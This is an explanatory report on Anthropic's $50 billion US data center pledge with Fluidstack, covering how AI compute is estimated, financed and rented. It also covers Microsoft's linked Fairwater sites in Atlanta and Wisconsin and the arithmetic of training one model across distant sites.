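# Anthropic's $50 billion data center investment in the United States

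## How AI companies obtained computing power before November 2025

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude language models. On 12 November 2025 it announced that it would invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure in the United States, starting with data centers in Texas and New York built with Fluidstack, a young cloud company. Until then it had mostly rented its computing power from much larger technology companies.

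AI developers need computing capacity, or compute, to train models and to run them each time somebody uses them, which is called inference. The compute used to train the most advanced models grows about fivefold a year, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, training soon requires more compute than any existing building can supply, which is why AI companies care so much about data centers.

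### What an AI data center contains

AI data centers do most of their calculation on accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI. The main kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Accelerators working on the same model constantly exchange data, so engineers pack them close together in cabinets called racks. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs. It is a little over two metres high and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws 10 kilowatts.

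In the machines that Amazon built for Anthropic, each server holds 16 Trainium2 chips, and dedicated high-speed cables join four servers into a unit of 64 chips. A separate network connects tens of thousands of these units within and between buildings.

The electricity turns into heat, and air removes heat too slowly for racks this dense. In most new AI data centers, a liquid flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes its heat to water, which carries it to equipment outdoors. A cooling tower may then evaporate some of the water, or an air-cooled chiller, which works like a large refrigerator, may save water by blowing outside air over its coils instead. The power comes from the public grid through a substation, from gas turbines beside the buildings, or from both. Diesel generators provide backup power during outages.

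The industry measures data centers in megawatts (MW) because the available electricity largely determines where companies can build them and how large they can be. Floor area and chip counts are poor measures of size because one rack can draw ten times as much power as another and chips differ in speed. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, roughly the average electricity use of Seattle.

A site's power can refer to either IT power or facility power, though. IT power, which contracts often call critical IT load, is the electricity available to the computers. Facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical ratio of facility power to IT power of 1.3, so a site with 1,000 MW of IT power needs a supply of about 1,300 MW. Companies often don't specify in announcements which figure they mean. Both figures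 measure capacity, and Epoch AI estimates that actual consumption averages 60–80% of it because machines are sometimes idle or need maintenance.

For the amount of computing a site can do, the usual unit is the H100-equivalent: the peak output of one H100, an Nvidia chip.

### How Epoch AI estimates the size of a site

Owners rarely publish these numbers for individual buildings. Many of the public figures come from a database that Epoch AI launched on 4 November 2025, eight days before Anthropic's announcement. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group arrives at the figures.

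Researchers first locate a site from news reports, company statements or satellite images. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data center has rows of cooling units with fans, a line of backup generators and a substation, all visible from above. Repeated images show when workers clear the land, finish the roofs and install the equipment. Local permits list the number and size of the generators and sometimes include plans for later buildings.

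The cooling equipment then yields an estimate of power, because it must be large enough to remove the heat that the computers give off. Using specifications for hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI worked out how much heat a unit can remove given its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas do the rest:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

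Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from sources other than the computers, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of facility power to IT power at full capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, an image showed seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model's estimate of their cooling capacity was 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

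If a company has disclosed its number of chips, Epoch AI can estimate power from that number, multiplying it by the power each chip's server draws and adding 14% for other IT equipment. Epoch trusts this method more but can seldom use it. To convert power to compute, it also needs the type of chip, and if nobody has disclosed that, it uses what the owner was buying a quarter earlier. The cost estimate is the crudest. It assumes a flat $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, construction and utilities, and ignores the actual price of the chips and any tax relief.

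Based on manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be twice or half the model's estimate. The model's results have fallen between 77% and 118% of reference values, but Epoch AI tuned the model partly on those same values, so the comparison somewhat overstates its accuracy. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 1,000 MW, there is therefore an 80% chance that the true figure is between about 710 and 1,400 MW.

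Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and arrived at an estimate of 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Combining several sources narrows the range. For each building at OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, six separate estimates of facility power ran from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. But satellite images cannot show who uses the chips, and that information is often confidential under contracts between AI companies and cloud companies.

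### Renting, leasing and owning

An AI company can rent compute from a cloud company, lease a building and fill it with chips, or own both the building and the chips. The choice determines who pays upfront and who loses money if demand for AI services is lower than expected.

When an AI company rents computing power, the cloud company pays upfront to buy the chips and build or lease the data center that houses them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate this business, and they compete with neoclouds, newer companies that specialise in AI computing. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, borrows money to buy GPUs for a particular customer, using the GPUs and the customer's contract as security. The customer's payments repay the loan by the time the contract ends, as Lockwood explains in notes on the company.

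If demand falls, who bears the loss depends on the contract. A customer who rents on demand can stop, leaving the cloud company with idle chips. Big customers more often sign take-or-pay contracts, which require them to pay whether or not they use the capacity. They then bear the loss until the contract ends, but it falls on the cloud company if they can't pay or don't renew. Neoclouds have little money to absorb such losses. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave had $14 billion of debt and another $34 billion of scheduled payments on leases that would start by 2028. It had paid $311 million in interest in one quarter.

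When an AI company leases a data center, a developer supplies the land, the power connection and the construction, usually through a separate company set up for that site. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) says the site company usually borrows from banks, insurers and investment funds, builds the data center, and repays them out of the rent. The lenders and the developer therefore pay the upfront cost of the building, but the tenant still has to buy the chips or find someone else who will buy them and lease them out. The servers and network make up about two thirds of the total cost, by Epoch AI's figures.

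The tenant also takes on a lease that usually outlasts its chips. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the useful life of a GPU cluster at four to five years and the length of a large data center lease at 15 years or more. A tenant whose business shrinks in year five could be left with ageing chips and ten more years of rent. If it stops paying, the developer and the lenders bear the loss. They can seize the building but must then find another tenant. Lenders therefore often want a backstop, a promise from a stronger company to cover the rent if the tenant fails to pay.

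A company that owns both the building and the chips pays for everything upfront and bears the whole of any loss. Only very rich companies could do this at the scale of a gigawatt. Google and Amazon can limit their losses by using spare chips for their own products or offering them to other customers. Even so, these companies were starting to come under financial strain. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, predicts that AI investment will outgrow the cash firms earn from operations and push them towards debt. A companion study, *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, describes how large technology companies have moved some of that borrowing off their balance sheets and into separate vehicles. It warns that a fall in demand would affect the insurers and private lenders that fund the vehicles, and the banks that give them credit lines.

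### Anthropic's suppliers in autumn 2025

Anthropic rented its computing power because it could not afford to own it. One gigawatt would have cost about $38 billion at Epoch AI's rate, and in November 2025 the company's annualised revenue was below $9 billion. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports, from the company's later share prospectus, that compute and infrastructure cost about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic also had significantly less compute than OpenAI at the end of that year. The companies it rented from had AI products of their own, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic later warned investors that such suppliers might put their own needs for compute first.

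Amazon was Anthropic's most important supplier. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic’s Multi-Cloud AI Factory* describes their November 2024 deal, in which Anthropic named Amazon's cloud business its primary cloud and training partner and committed to using Trainium chips for its largest models. The deal brought Amazon's total investment in Anthropic to $8 billion. Amazon then built Project Rainier, a group of data centers in several parts of the United States. The largest is on former farmland near New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic uses chips that Amazon owns.

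In October 2025 Amazon declared Rainier fully operational with nearly half a million Trainium2 chips, more than five times the compute Anthropic had used to train its earlier models. But DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) reported that only seven of the 30 planned buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts those seven at 398 MW of IT power and 300,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 800 watts and 0.6 of an H100's output per chip. It estimates their cost at $15.1 billion, including chips. The $11 billion DataCenterNews gave for the whole campus must therefore leave out much of the hardware, unless Amazon's own chips cost it far less than Epoch AI assumes.

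Epoch AI's method is hard to apply at New Carlisle because Amazon cools the site mostly with outside air, and the buildings lack the rows of fans that the cooling model needs. The estimate relies on permits, a statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that about 500,000 chips were running, and a rule of thumb that a building starts work about five months after its roof is complete. When the database launched, Epoch AI forecast that the site would pass 1 GW of facility power in January 2026. The database's later record shows only 626 MW of IT power until 23 March 2026, when five more buildings brought the total to 910 MW. With an allowance for cooling, that put the site above 1 GW of facility power about two months later than forecast.

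By October 2026 the estimate for New Carlisle had reached 1,037 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks it first among the sites it tracks, ahead of the 946 MW Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's xAI. The 91 MW lead is much smaller than the usual error in either figure. Epoch AI expects New Carlisle to have 1,925 MW of IT power in 2028, and DataCenterNews gives 2.2 GW for the completed campus. These figures are compatible if the 2.2 GW is facility power.

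Amazon also expected Claude to be running on more than one million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. New Carlisle could not have supplied them all, because at the same ratio of chips to output, the eleven buildings that Epoch AI counts as working by late December held fewer than 800,000. Some of the rest may have been at a site in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Amazon Ridgeland* describes the site as a likely part of Project Rainier but marks Anthropic's use of it as speculative.

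Google was Anthropic's second large supplier. Anthropic had used Google's cloud since 2023, and on 23 October 2025 Google Cloud (2025) announced an expansion to as many as one million TPUs. The expansion was worth tens of billions of dollars, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. Neither company said whether that figure covered only the computing equipment or the whole facility. Anthropic said in its own statement that its strategy was to use three kinds of chip, from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and that Amazon remained its main partner for training.

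The announcement's figure of "up to one million" TPUs is a maximum, and it came with no breakdown. Patel and colleagues estimated that Anthropic would rent 600,000 of the TPUs through Google Cloud, for about $42 billion over the life of the contract. It would buy the other 400,000 in finished racks, for about $10 billion, directly from Broadcom, the chip company that makes TPUs with Google. That comes to $70,000 for each rented chip and $25,000 for each purchased one, but the rent also pays for the building, electricity and upkeep. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) gives the same split, but it comes from the same firm, so it is not independent confirmation. Better support comes from Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, who said on an earnings call that Anthropic had placed a $10 billion order for TPU racks, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025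 Earnings*. TrendForce noted that Anthropic had since ordered another $11 billion worth.

The purchase meant that Anthropic would own hardware as well as rent it. Google houses and powers the TPUs it rents out, but a buyer of racks has to find a building, a power connection and people to install and maintain the machines. Patel and colleagues reported that Anthropic had turned to Fluidstack for that work.

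## What Anthropic announced on 12 November 2025

Anthropic (2025) announced the $50 billion investment in a statement on its website. The Texas and New York data centers would come first, with more sites to follow. Anthropic expected sites to come online throughout 2026. The project would create about 800 permanent jobs and 2,400 construction jobs.

Anthropic described the facilities as custom built to run its own workloads efficiently. A site with one tenant can be designed for a single kind of chip and a single kind of work, unlike a cloud company's data centers, which serve many customers. Anthropic gave no details of the design.

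Anthropic gave demand as its main reason for spending so much, and this was the only reason it supported with figures. It had more than 300,000 business customers, and the number of accounts bringing in over $100,000 a year at their current rate had grown nearly sevenfold in twelve months, from a base it didn't disclose. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, also said the sites would help Anthropic build more capable AI systems, which could then speed up scientific discovery. Anthropic tied the project to the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration had published in July 2025, saying the data centers would help maintain American leadership in AI and strengthen domestic technology infrastructure.

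Fluidstack (2025) published a nearly identical statement the same day. It called the $50 billion a deal with Anthropic and added that the permanent jobs would pay almost $144,000 a year on average. Neither company explained how it calculated the number of jobs.

Anthropic said it chose Fluidstack for its agility and its ability to deliver gigawatts of power quickly. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to spend $50B on US data center infrastructure* (2025) found the choice notable because larger suppliers such as CoreWeave were available. Fluidstack had reportedly raised only about $25 million from investors, though it had a credit line of more than $10 billion. SiliconANGLE thought Anthropic may have been attracted by Fluidstack's software, which sets up GPU clusters, restarts failed servers and moves work away from broken machines. Lockwood suggests that Anthropic also benefits from having Fluidstack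 as an intermediary with the companies that develop the sites, because Anthropic then doesn't have to own land, sign power agreements or maintain the machines.

### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic did not disclose the exact locations of the data centers in Texas and New York or their source of electricity, the Associated Press reported that day (O'Brien, 2025, *Anthropic says new $50B investment in data centers will create about 800*). TeraWulf, which develops data centers for cryptocurrency mining, had already disclosed Google-backed projects with Fluidstack in both states, but it declined to comment.

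Anthropic also did not name the chips. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner*, a database entry on a New York site beside Lake Ontario that Anthropic probably uses, estimates that the machines there are Google TPUs. SiliconANGLE guessed that Anthropic's chips might come from Nvidia, because Fluidstack's website advertised Nvidia clusters, but the guess was probably wrong for New York, at least.

The statement contained no figure for capacity either. The phrase "gigawatts of power" appeared only in the praise for Fluidstack. Anthropic said when the first sites would open but not when it would finish spending the money. Over two years, $50 billion would be $25 billion a year, almost three times Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time. Over ten years, it would be $5 billion a year, which the company could have paid from its existing revenue if it had few other costs.

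The most important omission was how much Anthropic itself would pay. It could not have covered the full $50 billion from its own funds, because it was unprofitable and, by SiliconANGLE's count, had raised about $33.7 billion from investors in total. Anthropic said only that it would "prioritize cost-effective, capital-efficient approaches". A capital-efficient approach ties up little of a company's own money, usually because somebody else buys the assets.

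### What "investment" could mean

Some of the press took the announcement to mean that Anthropic would own the data centers, as a company that invests in one normally does. The Decoder's *Anthropic bets $50 billion on US AI data centers* reported that the company aimed to build "its own data centers". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) was more careful, describing the project as the first major build-out that Anthropic had taken on directly instead of through cloud companies, without implying that Anthropic would own any of it.

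Anthropic's later accounts make ownership very unlikely. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) takes two figures from the company's share prospectus. In the first half of 2026, when the first sites should have been under construction or opening, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment, about 1% of $50 billion. By the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. According to Forlini, the prospectus describes a similar arrangement for later data centers, in which partners secure the land, power and buildings and Anthropic leases computing power from them.

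So Anthropic mostly pays rent. The $50 billion could be either what the partners spend on buildings and chips, which Anthropic's rent gradually repays, or the total Anthropic pays over the life of the contracts. The second sum would be larger for the same data centers, because rent also has to cover interest, the owners' profit and often the running costs.

There is better evidence that the figure includes chips. Lockwood describes tens of billions of dollars' worth of TPUs as part of the $50 billion partnership between Anthropic and Fluidstack. When Anthropic (2026) agreed in April 2026 to take more computing capacity from Google and Broadcom, it called the agreement a major expansion of its November 2025 commitment. That description would be odd if the original commitment covered only buildings.

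Epoch AI also traced the project's debt, and by August 2026 it had found $34.5 billion for TPU systems and about $15.2 billion for five data centers. The total is close to $50 billion, but this may be a coincidence, because lenders arranged much of the debt in early 2026, after the announcement, and loans need not cover a project's full cost.

### How much computing $50 billion buys

If the $50 billion covers both buildings and chips, Lake Mariner gives a simple way to convert it into computing capacity. Epoch AI projects that the site will have 378 MW of IT power in early 2027, at a total cost of $14.3 billion:

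$14.3 billion ÷ 0.378 GW ≈ $38 billion per GW

$50 billion ÷ $38 billion per GW ≈ 1.3 GW of IT power

Such a project would need about 1.7 GW of power, including cooling and electrical losses. At Lake Mariner's ratio of compute to power, it would provide about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, six times as many as Epoch AI counted in the first seven buildings at New Carlisle.

The calculation assumes that none of the money goes to electricity, staff or interest. It also assumes that a megawatt of TPUs costs the same as a megawatt of any other accelerator and that construction costs the same in Texas as in New York. The $14.3 billion figure for Lake Mariner does not independently test these assumptions, because Epoch AI calculated it from the flat rate it applies to every site.

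In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which excludes other IT equipment. Adding Epoch AI's usual 14% to the power to cover that equipment brings the cost to just under $39 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so the two estimates agree.

Other estimates differed more. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the brokerage Bernstein put the cost at about $35 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia had told investors $50–60 billion. Bernstein thought Nvidia was basing its figure on later, more expensive chips. In 2026 the chairman of Foxconn, a large AI server maker, estimated up to $47 billion per gigawatt for sites with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. At these prices, $50 billion buys between 0.8 and 1.4 GW. If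 those gigawatts include cooling, the IT power would be about a quarter lower.

The contracts are a more useful check on the project's size. The five data centers in Epoch AI's study of the debt have a total of 1.43 GW of IT power, and the chip loans cover more than 1 GW of TPUs. An estimate of 1.3 GW is therefore about right for the project that followed, regardless of what Anthropic meant by "investment".

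If the $50 billion is a total of future rent, the answer depends on what the rent includes and how long it runs. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, reports recent deals for Vera Rubin systems at about $16 million per megawatt per year. A building with power but no chips costs about $2 million per megawatt per year, though the price may sometimes be a little higher. ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data* (2026) reports that the lease TeraWulf and Anthropic signed in July 2026 for a site in Kentucky is worth $19 billion over 20 years for up to 401 MW, or about $2.4 million per megawatt per year.

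Rent for a site with chips includes the supplier's profit. To work out what the same service costs an owner, Epoch AI modelled a 1 GW site that belongs to a large cloud company and uses an earlier generation of Nvidia chips. It estimated a cost of $8.5 million per megawatt per year, including electricity, maintenance, staff, taxes and the purchase costs spread over the life of the equipment. That figure rises to about $13 million if the chips last three years and falls to $7 million if they last seven.

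| What the $50 billion pays for | Assumed price | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and chips | $38 billion per GW | 1.3 GW |
| Servers and networks only | $26 billion per GW | 1.9 GW |
| Land, construction and utilities only | $12 billion per GW | 4.2 GW |
| Five years of use at the owner's cost | $8.5 million per MW per year | 1.2 GW |
| Five years' rent, with chips | $16 million per MW per year | 0.6 GW |
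| Ten years' rent, building only | $2 million per MW per year | 2.5 GW |

The same headline can thus describe projects that differ sevenfold in size. The rental prices date from 2026, and the $16 million is for chips that Anthropic could not have rented in November 2025, so 0.6 GW is probably too low for the original plan. For the same money, a five-year contract priced close to the owner's cost would provide almost as much capacity as buying buildings and chips. This is one reason the ambiguity matters less than it first appears. The interpretations that give several gigawatts all exclude the cost of chips, but the evidence suggests that Anthropic included it.

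### The reaction and the rival pledges

The press treated the plan as the latest in a run of enormous projects. O'Brien reported it alongside Microsoft's announcement of the Atlanta data center and presented both as signs that the industry was still expanding despite "lingering financial concerns about a bubble". The worry was that companies were spending huge sums on infrastructure for AI startups that did not yet make a profit. Investors were also watching the intertwined deals between AI developers and their suppliers, including those between Anthropic and Amazon, which is both its investor and its supplier. Such deals make it harder to tell how much of the demand comes from people who use AI. O'Brien also mentioned environmental objections and rising electricity bills near the sites.

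To show how fast the industry was growing, he cited a count by the investment bank TD Cowen, which found that cloud companies leased more than 7.4 GW of US data center capacity in the third quarter of 2025. CRE Daily's *Hyperscale Leasing Boom Drives Record Data Center Growth* gives 7 GW for all of 2024. Oracle leased 5.4 GW of the record quarterly total, largely to serve OpenAI.

Google came second with 600 MW and Fluidstack third, ahead of Amazon with 300 MW, so Fluidstack must have leased between 300 and 600 MW. CRE Daily lists this capacity as for Anthropic. If that is correct, part of the $50 billion project was already under contract before Anthropic announced it.

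The Real Deal (2025), a property news outlet, judged that the plan put Anthropic in the same arena as its larger competitors, but their pledges were about ten times the size. OpenAI had presented Stargate as a $500 billion program in the United States before expanding it abroad, and Meta planned to spend $600 billion there. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of total commitments of "about $1.4 trillion over the next 8 years", according to a report on LexisNexis (2025). That averages $175 billion a year.

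The largest cloud companies were already spending at this scale. Channel Dive (2025) put Amazon's capital spending for 2025 at roughly $125 billion, so Anthropic's pledge equalled less than five months of Amazon's spending. It put Google's at $93 billion and reported that Oracle had raised its annual figure to $50 billion.

These totals measure different things, though. Capital spending is what a company pays for assets in a given year, while a pledge can cover many years and include other companies' money. The same building can also count towards both Oracle's spending and OpenAI's commitments, so adding the totals would exaggerate the size of the boom.

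Relative to revenue, Anthropic's pledge was large but much smaller than OpenAI's. The $50 billion was between five and six times Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025, which was roughly $9 billion. OpenAI's $1.4 trillion was more than 50 times the $25 billion in annualised revenue that it passed in February 2026.

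## How Microsoft linked data centers in Atlanta and Wisconsin

On the day Anthropic announced its investment, Microsoft said it had opened a data center near Atlanta and connected it to another in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, about 700 miles (1,130 km) away. Both are part of Fairwater, Microsoft's series of AI data centers. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* described them as the start of an "AI superfactory", in which sites in different states work together on one job, such as training a large model. Microsoft expected such jobs to take weeks instead of months and planned to connect more sites that were then under construction.

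The Atlanta site had been running since October 2025. Microsoft named OpenAI, its own AI Superintelligence Team and its Copilot assistants as users. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft brings Atlanta-based AI ‘super factory’ online* (2025) added xAI and the French developer Mistral AI. The evidence for those two is weaker, because Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists only OpenAI and Microsoft, both as likely users.

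Reports also differ on where the site is. Rough Draft Atlanta (2025), a local news outlet, placed it in South Fulton County near Palmetto, while Epoch AI places it in Fayetteville, a city south of Atlanta. Epoch AI is probably right, since it has followed the buildings in satellite and drone images. It also reports that the developer QTS built the site and that Microsoft is the tenant. Microsoft therefore owns the chips here but rents the buildings, even though it could afford to own both.

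The Wisconsin end of the link wasn't ready in November. CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says* had reported in September that the site would open in early 2026, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* dates its first working building to 16 April 2026. Mujtaba reports in *Microsoft’s Fairwater AI Datacenter Goes Live Early* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, posted that the site was going live ahead of schedule. The link therefore probably carried no large training run between the two Fairwater sites in its first five months. Atlanta could still work with other machines, because the same network reached Microsoft's older AI supercomputers, according to the company's *Infinite scale* (2025).

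### Inside a Fairwater site

The basic unit is Nvidia's standard 72-GPU rack, filled with Blackwell-generation chips. Nvidia sells these chips in GB200 modules, which each combine two GPUs with a CPU. Within a rack, each GPU can exchange data with the others at 1.8 terabytes per second. A rack draws about 140 kW and a row of racks about 1,360 kW, so a row holds nine or ten racks, or roughly 700 GPUs.

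Microsoft connects all the racks at a site in a single flat network. Large computer networks usually have several tiers of switches, and each switch that data passes through adds a small delay. Fairwater's network has only two tiers, and each GPU connects to it at 800 gigabits (0.1 terabytes) per second.

A two-tier network this large is hard to build because switches have a limited number of ports. If every switch has *k* ports, a lower switch uses half of them for GPUs and half for links to the upper tier, and the network can connect at most *k*²/2 GPUs at full speed. With 64 ports, the limit is 2,048 GPUs. Engineers can raise it to 131,072 by splitting each 800-gigabit port into eight 100-gigabit ports, which gives each switch 512 ports. Each GPU then divides its traffic among eight parallel connections. Microsoft did not describe its wiring in this much detail, but it reported exceeding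 the usual limits with existing switches, and its software does spread the pieces of a message over many routes.

The buildings have two floors to shorten the cables. In a very large single-story hall, a rack at the edge is far from most of the others. With a second floor, engineers can also place racks above and below each other. Shorter cables cost less, fail less often and carry data with less delay. But the builders had to support the weight of the upper floor and find routes for the coolant pipes.

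The cooling liquid circulates in a closed loop between the chips and a large chiller plant outside the building, and none of it evaporates. Filling the Atlanta system took as much water as 20 homes use in a year, and Microsoft designed it to run for at least six years before the water needs replacing. The design saves water but uses some additional power, because the chillers run on electricity.

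Microsoft also left out most of the usual backup power in Atlanta. The GPUs have no on-site generators or batteries to keep them running during an outage, because the company judged the local grid reliable enough. It expects power to be available 99.99% of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of outage a year. It expects to get this for the price of a system that is available 99.9% of the time, which allows almost nine hours. A training run can survive an outage if the software regularly saves the state of the model, though it loses the work done since the last save. Epoch AI's images of the Wisconsin site show backup generators beside the first building, so either the two sites differ or those generators serve other equipment.

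Training poses an unusual problem for the grid because the site's demand for power rises and falls sharply as thousands of GPUs calculate together and then wait for data together. Microsoft runs extra computing work during the quiet periods, limits the GPUs' power and uses energy storage at the site to smooth out the remaining swings.

Microsoft described "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs at each site, but that was more than Atlanta had when it opened. Epoch AI estimates that the first two buildings provided 388,000 H100-equivalents. A Blackwell GPU has about 2.5 times the peak output of an H100, so this comes to roughly 150,000 GPUs. The same calculation gives about 300,000 in Atlanta and 180,000 in Wisconsin by the summer of 2026.

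### Why Microsoft used two power grids

Microsoft built far apart because of land and electricity, although a single campus would have been simpler to run. These constraints made dividing the work among several places attractive, "and at this point necessary". According to SiliconANGLE, Microsoft draws on different regional grids to avoid exhausting the supply in any one of them.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* explains why power is in short supply. In the United States, a request to connect a load of 200 MW or more to the grid takes over 55 months to process. Utilities hesitate to build power lines for one enormous customer that might leave or go bankrupt, and often prefer several smaller customers they could replace. Many existing lines can't carry several gigawatts. But some power plants run only at times of peak demand, and data centers built near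 them could use their spare capacity.

Epoch AI studied a hypothetical 10 GW training run split among 23 data centers in the eastern half of the country. Each would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare, and 4,800 km of fiber would connect them in a ring. Epoch AI concluded that the run would take at most 5% longer than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion cost of the data centers, excluding chips.

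At the same prices, a link from Atlanta to Wisconsin with the capacity Epoch AI assumed would cost a little under $80 million: about $68 million to lay fiber over 1,130 km and $10 million for switches at the two ends. Even if the real route were twice as long, the link would cost less than 1% of the $24.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the Atlanta site and its chips. Microsoft probably paid less for new construction because it already had some of the fiber.

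Cost is therefore a weak objection to linked sites, and the practical objections are stronger. Every link adds a point of failure, the software becomes more complicated, and a company has to get permits from several states. A future training method might also require more communication than a long link can carry, and a single large campus could adapt to it more easily. For these reasons, Epoch AI expected companies to build single sites as large as they could and link them only when they had no better choice. Microsoft is linking its sites and also plans to expand the Wisconsin one to more than 2 GW.

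### How two sites train one model

Both sites hold a complete copy of the model and work on different parts of the training data, a method called data parallelism. A model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts little by little. One step of training goes as follows:

1. The software divides a batch of data between the sites according to their computing power. By Epoch AI's July 2026 estimates, Atlanta would receive 63% and Wisconsin 37%.
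2. Each site runs its share through its copy of the model and calculates an update, which specifies how much to raise or lower every parameter to reduce the model's errors.
3. The GPUs at each site combine their updates, so that only one combined set has to travel between the states.
4. The sites exchange their sets and average them, giving more weight to the site that processed more data:

average update = 0.63 × Atlanta's update + 0.37 × Wisconsin's update

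5. Both sites apply the average. Their copies are identical again, and the next step can begin.

A large training run repeats this hundreds of thousands of times or more. If one part is slow, all the other GPUs sit idle until it finishes, as Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said in the company's announcement. How long the exchange takes depends on the distance between the sites and on how much data the link can carry at once.

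Distance is the smaller problem. Light travels through glass fiber at about 200,000 km per second, two thirds of its speed in empty space:

1,130 km ÷ 200,000 km/s ≈ 5.6 milliseconds one way

A round trip between Atlanta and Wisconsin would take a little over 11 milliseconds on a straight cable. Real cables follow roads and railways, and the equipment along the way adds delay. NVIDIA measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between two data centers about 1,000 km apart, twice the straight-line figure. At the same ratio, the trip between Atlanta and Wisconsin would take about 24 milliseconds.

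The amount of data matters more. Suppose the model has one trillion parameters and the software stores the update for each one in 16 bits, which is common. Each site then has to send the other 16 terabits. Microsoft announced the length of its fiber but not the speed of the link, so any calculation has to assume one. At 100 terabits per second (Tbps):

16 terabits ÷ 100 Tbps = 0.16 seconds

Other speeds give very different results. The equipment in Epoch AI's study sends 64 channels of light through each pair of fibers, at 800 gigabits per second per channel.

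| Assumed link | Speed | Time to send 16 terabits |
|---|---|---|
| Business internet connection | 0.01 Tbps | 27 minutes |
| One channel of light | 0.8 Tbps | 20 seconds |
| One pair of fibers | 51.2 Tbps | 0.31 seconds |
| About two pairs | 100 Tbps | 0.16 seconds |
| Link in Epoch AI's 10 GW study | 6,000 Tbps | 0.003 seconds |

How much 0.16 seconds matters depends on how long the sites take to calculate their updates. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, was trained on batches of up to 63 million tokens, according to Epoch AI. For a model with a trillion parameters, a batch of that size takes about 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations. Together the two sites have a peak speed of 2.4 × 10²¹ operations per second, of which a training run might achieve 30%, so the calculation would take about half a second. If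 the GPUs then waited for the exchange, including the 24 milliseconds of delay, each step would take about a third longer.

Many recent models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. This reduces the calculation needed but not the size of the update, so exchanging updates takes even longer relative to calculating them.

Engineers can send the first parts of an update while the GPUs are still calculating the rest. They can also use bigger batches and exchange updates less often, though beyond a certain size extra data in a batch adds little. Or they can add fiber. At 6,000 Tbps the exchange would take less than 0.03 seconds, almost all of it latency, and the step would be only about 5% longer even if sending and calculating didn't overlap.

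This explains why Microsoft built its own network, which it calls the AI WAN (wide area network), instead of using shared lines. The network's 120,000 miles of fiber run across the United States, though SiliconANGLE mistakenly placed them all at the Atlanta facility. The cable routes are probably much shorter than that, because Microsoft's technical account gives the figure in "fiber miles", which normally count each strand in a cable separately. Epoch AI's study assumes cables with 288 strands. At that size, 120,000 fiber miles would make only about 420 miles of cable, less than the distance from Atlanta to Mount Pleasant, so Microsoft must have used cables with fewer strands on at least some routes, or counted differently.

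Even a fast link between sites is much slower than the network inside one. If the roughly 180,000 GPUs in Wisconsin shared 100 terabits per second, each would have less than 0.6 gigabits per second, which is less than a thousandth of its 800-gigabit connection to the other GPUs in the building. The two sites can work as one supercomputer only if the software keeps most communication within each site.

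### What tests of distant training have found

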